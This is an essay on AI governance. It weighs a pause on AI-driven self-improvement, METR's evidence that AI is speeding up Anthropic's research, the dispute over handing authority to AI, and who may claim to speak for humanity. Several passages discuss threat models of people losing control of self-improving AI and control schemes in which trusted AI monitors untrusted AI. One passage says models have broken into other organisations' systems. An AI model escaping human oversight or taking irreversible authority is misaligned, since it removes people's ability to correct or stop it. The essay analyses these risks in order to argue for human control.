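wolajacy's mechanism also applies more to some pauses than others. A worldwide halt on new frontier models could frighten investors, many of whom have paid for growth they expect. A 90-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor would let companies keep selling their products and training new models with human researchers. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, which at least shows that a short one needn't cause a panic.

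Even an AI winter, a long period of little investment, would probably end. By wolajacy's own account, Moore's law would still hold, so building a frontier model would get cheaper until somebody wanted to try again. The essay therefore makes a better case that a pause could last for decades than that it would last forever. Decades of delay would still be terrible for people who are ill now, but a later generation could restart the industry. It might have no way to regain control of a system it couldn't switch off.

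### How much AI research AI already does

The argument is more urgent if self-improvement has begun. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best outside evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

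METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index might overstate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers were still in charge and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

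Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model gave a much higher number in informal polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge the effect.

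The two numbers could also both be right. Suppose a research project used to take 24 months, and AI makes half of it 12 times as fast but doesn't help with the other half. The project now takes 13 months (12 for the unchanged half and 1 for the rest), so the company works about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 12 months, and the company could go faster only if AI began to help with the other half.

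*My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's study, uses this kind of reasoning to reach a lower estimate. It puts the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall progress, because engineering is just one part of the research and progress also depends on computing power for experiments, larger training runs and better data.

Others expect the remaining obstacles to be overcome quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation suggests full self-improvement may be less than a year away. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion, partly because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

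Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but withholding the details means the public would have to give or refuse permission without seeing the best evidence, unless people it trusts can see it on the public's behalf. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's reviewers also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so the company's own summary isn't a good substitute for that evidence.

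The evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company. It doesn't show that people have lost control of that research or soon will. But the option-value argument doesn't depend on showing either, because in the example a 20% chance of a permanent loss was enough to justify waiting.

### The handover dispute

People could also lose control by giving it away. On 25 November Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI rather than fight to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, which summarises the report, says rival executives were increasingly challenging this view. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to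 AI," according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Anthropic denied the accusation, and Amodei called it absurd. A spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that he compared the case for governance by AI to the old claim that autocrats decide better and faster than democracies. He doubts that claim, but thinks that people shouldn't give up self-government for efficiency even if it were true, and that this objection "applies word for word against governance by AI."

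The public record favours Amodei's denial, which thezvi found consistent with his other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation that Amodei didn't give. thezvi also suspects that what Axios attributed to "top AI executives" was largely a claim that OpenAI often spreads. Amodei's rivals have a commercial reason to make Anthropic look sinister, and he accused them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. But none of this shows what his employees believe in private.

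Amodei thinks AI that governs people is a terrible idea, but that AI that does a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often useful. The distinction is less clear when the task is to advise a government or to build the next AI system. Suppose an official has to approve every decision that an AI system recommends about a city's hospitals. After a few years she no longer understands its reasons, nobody remembers how to run the hospitals without it, and she approves everything. She still has the legal authority to decide, but a better test of who is in control is whether she could refuse a recommendation and the hospitals would keep working.

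Amodei accepts part of this concern. He wants limits on self-improvement and says Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control. He would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor others and keep any untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. He believes people will lose control on the current path and that his plan would require capping the rate of progress.

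thezvi doubts that any such plan would work, and sees no acceptable way to avoid a handover except not to build superintelligence. If he is right, a vote to build superintelligence is also a vote for a handover, and voters should know that before they cast it. If Barak is right, people can have very capable AI and stay in control, but only if someone limits the pace. Both views support a limit on self-improvement, although they disagree about how long it should last.

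### Can a majority give away its power?

Suppose that most voters, properly informed, wanted AI systems to govern them, perhaps because they were tired of politicians and impressed by how well the systems ran everything else. It would be odd to stop these voters in the name of democracy.

John Stuart Mill dealt with a similar puzzle in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that adults should be free to live as they like if they don't harm others, but not to sell themselves into slavery. A person's choices should be respected for the sake of his freedom, and by selling himself he gives up all his later choices. Mill wrote that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free." One could say the same about a majority. Its decision should be obeyed because people should govern themselves, but this decision would stop them from ever doing so again.

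The case against letting a majority permanently hand over power is in some ways stronger than the case against letting someone choose to become a slave, since he gives up only his own freedom. The majority would also give away the power of people who voted no, of children, and of people not yet born.

But Mill's argument doesn't rule out every transfer of power. Democracies let central banks set interest rates and let international courts settle disputes. In 1973 Britain gave some of its powers to what later became the European Union. It voted to take them back in 2016 and left in 2020, after a long and expensive process. A government could let an AI system set bus timetables, or even interest rates, as long as it could take that power back.

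A ban on handing over power also constrains later majorities, which some might object to. But because they can repeal it, the ban constrains them much less than a permanent handover, which they could not reverse even if they regretted it.

An expiry date isn't enough to keep a transfer of power reversible. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Stormtroopers surrounded the deputies, and the Communist members were in prison or in hiding, so the vote was hardly free. The law was due to expire after four years, but by then nobody could refuse to renew it. Germany's present constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, however large the majority.

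By the same reasoning, even a large majority shouldn't allow self-improvement that no one can stop, because later voters would need to be able to stop it if the majority turned out to be wrong. But a legislature could let a company's models do more of the research for a year, provided that outsiders confirm during that year that people can still stop the work.

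## Claims to speak for humanity

Outsiders who check whether people can still stop a company's AI research would be acting on behalf of billions of people who had never heard of them. Company founders, campaigners and heads of government also claim to act or speak for humanity. Humanity has no way to choose representatives, so it chose none of these people, but some of their claims are still much better than others.

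### Authorisation and accountability

A defendant who hires a lawyer authorises her to speak for him in court, and she is accountable to him because he can dismiss her. Voters authorise a member of parliament by electing her, and hold her accountable by later deciding whether to re-elect her.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin found that many theories defined representation by authorisation or accountability alone. She thought what the representative does in between mattered most, and that these theories left it out. A lawyer could have a signed contract and a client who is free to dismiss her, and still sleep through the trial. Pitkin defined representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them."

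Nobody meets this standard for the whole of humanity. Someone can try to act in everybody's interest, but can't respond to eight billion people who disagree with one another and have mostly never heard of them. Still, a representative doesn't seem to need to be elected. It's hard to believe that Martin Luther King didn't represent the Black Americans he marched for, although they hadn't elected him.

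### Representation as a claim

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, treats representation as something people claim, and not as a fact that an election creates. Suppose the head of an AI company tells the United Nations that humanity longs for new cures and that his company will deliver them safely. Saward would divide this claim into five parts:

- *Maker:* the person who makes the claim, here the chief executive.
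- *Subject:* whoever is supposed to do the representing, here the company.
- *Object:* the picture of the people represented, here a humanity that longs for cures.
- *Referent:* the actual people, including those who would rather wait.
- *Audience:* the people who hear the claim and can accept or reject it, here the UN delegates.

The object of a representative claim is the speaker's description of the people he speaks for, and the referent is the people themselves. The two differ as Rembrandt's self-portrait differs from Rembrandt. Every speaker describes people selectively, and they can object that the description doesn't fit them, which Saward calls "reading back". In the 2005 British election, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply worried about immigration, and the result gave him little support.

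*Making representations* objects that the referent is unnecessary, because people can dispute a portrayal of themselves by offering another. This may be right as philosophy, but it changes little in practice, since the translator in Nairobi still needs a way to say that the portrayal is wrong, whatever theorists call her.

Saward's account describes claims without judging them, so a swindler's claim has the same five parts as a trade union's. It also leaves open whose acceptance counts. Wilker points out in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation* that Saward's audience can be the group itself, the wider electorate or the officials who make the decision. UN delegates might accept a chief executive's claim to speak for humanity even if most people would reject it.

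### People who appoint themselves

In 2000 *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" The charity was speaking for the world's poor in talks about debt, although they had never voted for it. Montanaro takes the question seriously in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, where she calls people and groups who claim to speak for others without an election or a government post "self-appointed representatives". King was one, and so is the musician Bono, who has met leaders of rich countries on behalf of Africans.

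Montanaro thinks self-appointed representatives can improve a democracy by speaking for people whom elections leave out. The translator can't vote in California, so a campaigner there might be the only person who mentions her. But a self-appointed representative may serve his donors instead. Montanaro wants us to treat him as a representative so that we remember what he owes to the people he speaks for.

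People can feel that an unelected activist represents them. *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy*, published in The Loop, describes an experiment in Sweden, Germany, Italy and Romania. It found that exposure to activists who shared their views could affect people's satisfaction with democracy, especially if their party had ended up outside government. However, this is evidence only of how people feel, and they can feel well represented by someone they have no power to correct.

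In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff discusses what people should consider before speaking for others. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote first-person stories about Native Canadian women. At a book fair in Montreal, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were taking up the attention that theirs needed, and she agreed. Alcoff thinks people should sometimes speak for others, because refusing to would abandon anyone who can't get a hearing. But she wants speakers to ask why they feel the urge to speak, what their words are likely to do, and whether they could speak *with* the people concerned. For example, an executive who says that poor countries need AI quickly could invite people from those countries to join the discussion.

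Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, argued in 2014 that it matters little that no one elected Oxfam. In her view, the greater danger is that aid organisations misuse their power. A famous charity may drown out a local one, for instance, even if it never claims to represent anyone. Her argument matters even more for AI, because a company can train a model that endangers humanity without claiming to speak for humanity. It is more useful to ask what the company's chief executive can do to other people, and who can stop him, than to ask who elected him.

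### Speaking for, speaking about, and acting for someone's benefit

Suppose a hospital patient is too weak to talk. A nurse says the patient is in pain, the patient's brother says she doesn't want another operation, and a charity pays for a better bed. The nurse speaks *about* the patient, the brother speaks *for* her, and the charity acts *for her benefit*. The nurse needs to be accurate, but she doesn't need the patient's permission to report what she sees. The brother needs some authority, because the doctors may act on his answer as if it were the patient's. The charity needs neither as long as the patient can refuse the bed.

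People who talk about humanity often shift between describing people, speaking for them, and promising to act for their good. "Most people are worried about AI" is a description, and polls can support it. Someone who says "People demand a ban" is speaking for them, and a company that says "Our technology will benefit everyone" is promising to act for their good. If nobody can avoid the technology, the company is acting on people who haven't consented.

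Four questions help to judge any such claim. Authorisation and accountability supply two of them, reading back supplies another, and the worries about donors and power supply the last:

1. Who authorised the speaker?
2. Who can withdraw that authority?
3. Can the people he speaks for object, and will anyone who matters hear them?
4. Does he gain from the claim?

The table gives rough answers for five kinds of speaker.

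| Speaker | Authorised by | Can be stopped by | Can those spoken for object and be heard? | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a mission to benefit humanity | Founders and owners | Founders, owners and governments | They can object, but the company need not answer | Sales, staff and goodwill |
| Executive before the UN Security Council | The states that invite him, as a witness | Those states, by not inviting him again | Only through their governments | Influence over his company's future rules |
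| Campaigner who cites polls | Nobody | Donors, or later polls that contradict him | Partly, through other polls and groups | Donations and influence |
| Advocate for future generations | A government or donors | Whoever appointed her | No | A salary or influence |
| Elected head of government | That country's voters | The same voters | Voters can, foreigners mostly can't | Votes and national advantage |

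The answers show how far other people should let the speaker decide for them, but a bad answer doesn't make what the speaker says false. An unelected scientist may be right about the danger of AI when a president with a large majority is wrong.

### Companies with a mission to benefit everyone

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and its 2018 charter adds, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone the law obliges to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance. The orphan didn't choose the trustee, so OpenAI's claim doesn't fail just because nobody elected it. But a court can make the trustee show his accounts and remove him if he spends the money on himself, whereas humanity can't take OpenAI to court for neglecting this duty.

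Mission statements also leave "benefit" undefined. Cohen and Suzor (2024) note in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that frontier companies and governments both promise to serve the public interest, and that this agreement hides deep disagreement about what the promise requires. A year's delay might benefit the translator and be a disaster for a patient. Both could appeal to the same mission statement, and the company would decide between them.

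The promise still has some value because employees and journalists can quote it against the company, which they couldn't do if it promised only profits. But it doesn't give the company the right to decide how much danger everybody faces.

### Amodei's answer to "Who elected you?"

Amodei doesn't claim such a right. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." The interview aired in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Townhall places it in November 2026, apparently because a clip was circulating on social media again. The earlier date fits the programme's own write-up, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, where Anthropic's valuation is given as $183 billion. The company was worth about $2 trillion when it listed a year later. Amodei therefore made the admission about ten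 months before he called for a slower pace.

His answer was honest, and better than pretending to have a mandate, but it did not reduce his power. He is still making decisions for people who never gave him permission, and they will want to know when he plans to stop.

### Executives at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue briefed the 15 members of the UN Security Council. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and should involve governments accountable to their people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He asked for common standards for testing models and an agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs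 press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports.

In most of these statements, the executives spoke about humanity rather than for it, as expert witnesses should. They know things about their models that diplomats don't, and they told the Council that companies shouldn't decide alone. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that the companies leading the race can't be trusted to guarantee safety (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023) lists the political power that comes from developing AI as one of its two central issues.

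The executives also had something to gain. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks, a claim that could help it sell software to the governments whose foreign ministers were present. ABC News notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week or so since their leaders first called for pacing. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) warns, as Czerniawski does, that regulation could favour the leading labs over smaller rivals.

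Altman has disclaimed authority for years. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, he once said that control of large AI models must pass to all people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* reports that he told leaders at a G7 summit, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He can fairly say that governments didn't accept the offer. He told Axios that he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework after he testified in 2023, but it never did.

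Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, answered that excuse at the Council. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He said it comes from the companies' own choices. If he is right, a company that wants to give up power could begin before any parliament orders it to.

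The UN Security Council represents humanity poorly. The Stimson Center, a research institute, observes that its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Each of the five permanent members has a veto, and neither Kenya nor India had a seat in 2026. The governments at the meeting also disagreed. Britain and France wanted more control over the AI companies, while the United States opposed a global regulator. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

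### Campaigners, advocates for the unborn and presidents

A campaigner can fairly quote a poll on the pace of AI to report what people said. He goes too far when he treats the result as a mandate for his own bill, since the respondents never read the bill and can't dismiss him. Campaigners also benefit from alarm, because frightened people donate. The same standard applies to a lobbyist who says that consumers demand faster innovation.

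Advocates for future generations have the weakest connection to the people they speak for, because people who aren't born yet can't correct them. An advocate could claim that people in 2200 would want us to slow down or to hurry, and nobody from 2200 could contradict either claim. A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions and reviews their work but can't overrule them. Living people who disagree with the commissioner's advice can therefore still argue successfully against it.

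An elected president has better credentials to speak for his own country than anyone else on the list, but they don't entitle him to speak for humanity. Trump could keep the United States out of a global regulator, but he couldn't accept a risk on the translator's behalf. China's president, Xi Jinping, told Trump that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and make it serve public welfare. The aim is worthwhile, but Chinese voters can't remove him if he fails to pursue it.

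### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked the public

Both companies have tried to give the public a say. In May 2023, OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, which offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design and test ways for people to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to the Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, the winners' methods ranged from deliberative polling to red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

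OpenAI suggested questions such as when an AI system should criticise public figures. Its call for proposals, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, said the experiments were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding". OpenAI later set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and made some changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

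Anthropic's project, Collective Constitutional AI, was more concrete. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a list of written principles. During training, a model compares possible answers against a principle, and its preferences become training data. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tested what would happen if members of the public wrote the principles:

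1. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population roughly, used an online platform called Polis. They voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements with broad support and reworded them as principles. About half of the ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution.
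3. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from this exercise in training a model it released. The clause asked Claude to be considerate of people with disabilities. That is an improvement for some users, but a small result from 1,000 people's work.

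The Odyssean Institute thinks the participants knew too little and quotes vague statements such as "AI should be more convenient", but a few of these among more than a thousand are weak evidence. A more serious limitation is that all the participants were American. Cohen and Suzor add that a company that chooses the questions may, intentionally or not, leave out the ones that threaten its business. They prefer arrangements that let outsiders challenge a company without an invitation. This requires ways for people to organise, a separation of powers, and information that doesn't come from the company.

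### How, but not whether

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, goes further and calls these consultations little more than market research, because a company asks people how they would adjust its technology but never whether it should build it. He thinks a democratic process would have to start with that decision, and that Amodei has already made it for everyone else.

Lovely also noticed a problem with the timing of joint governance. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that he could imagine a combination of elected governments jointly governing Anthropic's technology in some way, and that arranging this "would be the work of years". But he has also written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If both predictions are right, the governments will take on this role after the most important decisions have been made.

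The companies have some good reasons for asking the public only how AI should behave. People can judge a chatbot's behavior from their own experience, and the company can act on their answers the next month. Altman told Axios that lawmakers find it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. Amodei considered letting representative governments contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are so slow. He also fears that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

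A company's own panel should not make a binding decision on whether to build superintelligence. If 1,000 Americans recruited by Anthropic voted to build it, the vote would give Anthropic no right to endanger Kenyans, though the company might be tempted to claim that it did. A company can still ask the question and publish the answer. A panel that opposed building superintelligence would embarrass the company, which may explain why companies haven't been eager to ask.

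Lovely makes a representative claim too. He writes that no one voted for this, "nor would they if given the chance." Nobody authorised him to say how people would vote, and polling counts against such a sweeping prediction, since many Americans said they would accept even superhuman AI once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. His point that nobody has properly asked the public is much stronger than his prediction.

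### How much power a company hands over

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much of a decision an organisation has given to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the machine. Their own example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the table applies the scale to how long a company must wait before it uses a new model to build the next one.

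| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company sets the wait |
| 1 | Informs the company | A panel recommends 90 days, and the company does as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a rule that applies by default | The company can change or veto the 90 days only by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must wait 90 days if that is feasible |
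| 4 | Starts automatically | Every new frontier model triggers a binding decision |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how panels meet |

By these definitions, Democratic Inputs and Collective Constitutional AI belong at level 1, the weakest form of input. A company can be at different levels for different decisions. It could let the public write binding rules for its chatbot's tone (level 3) while keeping the pace of training at level 0. The claim that a company has "democratised" its AI is therefore unclear unless it specifies which decision the company handed over.

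A higher level can be worse. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed, unrepresentative or easy for outsiders to manipulate. They think companies should still want to move up the scale, because sharing some decisions would harm them less than forced reorganisation or a collapse of public trust. This is plausible for a dispute about political speech but less so for pace, where a binding vote could make a company lose its lead. A company would probably move past level 1 on pace only if a law required it.

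### Messages to extraterrestrials

Astronomers have argued for fifty years about sending messages to extraterrestrials, another case in which a few people act for everyone. In November 1974 Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a three-minute message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. It included a simple picture of a human being. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that it was dangerous to reveal our existence to creatures who might be hostile.

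The danger of sending messages to other civilisations is very speculative, but nobody can call back a radio signal. In 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, signed a statement asking for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another message. Two years later a small organisation called METI International sent one anyway, from a radar in Norway, to a star 12 light years away, so no reply could arrive before the 2040s. METI's president, Douglas Vakoch, argues that any civilisation able to harm us could already detect our radio and television signals. He may be right, but he and a few colleagues made that decision for the whole planet.

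In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general problem with such decisions that they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a message would be dangerous, and 20 observatories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any one of them can send it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The most optimistic observatory decides for everyone, even if all 20 are careful. If a majority had to agree, the chance of sending it would be less than one in a billion.

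The same arithmetic is a reason not to give every observatory a veto. If the message were safe and each observatory had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would also be a 64% chance that at least one would block it. The curse therefore supports deciding together rather than always refusing.

As with sending messages to aliens, the frontier AI company least worried about a danger can go ahead while the others wait, although there are fewer such companies than radio telescopes. The evidence of danger is much better for AI, since models have already broken into other organisations' systems, while no alien has ever answered a message. Delaying AI would also do much more harm. Nobody dies because a message to the stars leaves ten years late, so even a weak objection can justify that delay, but patients hoping for a cure have a reason to object to delaying AI.

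### Can anyone represent humanity?

The International Seabed Authority has a legal duty to act for all of humanity. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. It has about 170 members. Governments authorised it and can leave it, and environmental groups can attend its meetings and speak. The Authority also stands to collect royalties from the mining it approves, so it might gain from granting approval.

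A treaty can make an organization humanity's legal representative without ensuring that powerful countries accept its authority. The International Seabed Authority has this legal status, which gives it a much stronger claim to speak for humanity than AI companies have. But the United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without waiting for the Authority.

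Humanity doesn't have a single opinion about AI for a good enough institution to discover and report. A patient might want faster progress, a translator might want safety and perhaps a share of the profits, and others want the whole industry to disappear. Anyone who claims to speak for all of them has to leave out these differences. Saward would say that no representative, even of a small town, captures their people completely. He is right, but townspeople, unlike humanity as a whole, can vote out a representative who misrepresents them too badly.

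Protecting humanity is easier than representing it. The 1948 Genocide Convention protects people who never heard of its drafters, and few people think the drafters needed to win a worldwide election first. They could know that almost nobody wants to be murdered without knowing what else each person wanted. The same reasoning could support a rule against exposing the whole world to a serious danger without outside checks.

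Those who claim to protect humanity still need scrutiny. Altman warned the Security Council that anyone who claims to be the sole trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). The warning applies to a company that races because it thinks its rivals are less careful, and to a government that bans research for everyone's good and won't hear objections. Altman's own proposal needs the same scrutiny, because OpenAI is one of the companies that would be selling the technology involved. In July he called for a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports.

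Protection also can't settle what people should do with AI once it is reasonably safe, or how long a patient should wait for a little more safety. Several people who each represent a particular group are more useful on those questions than one person who claims to speak for humanity. A hearing on a 90-day wait could take evidence from a patients' association, a translators' union in Nairobi and the company that wants to train the model. They would disagree, but each could speak for itself without claiming to represent the others.
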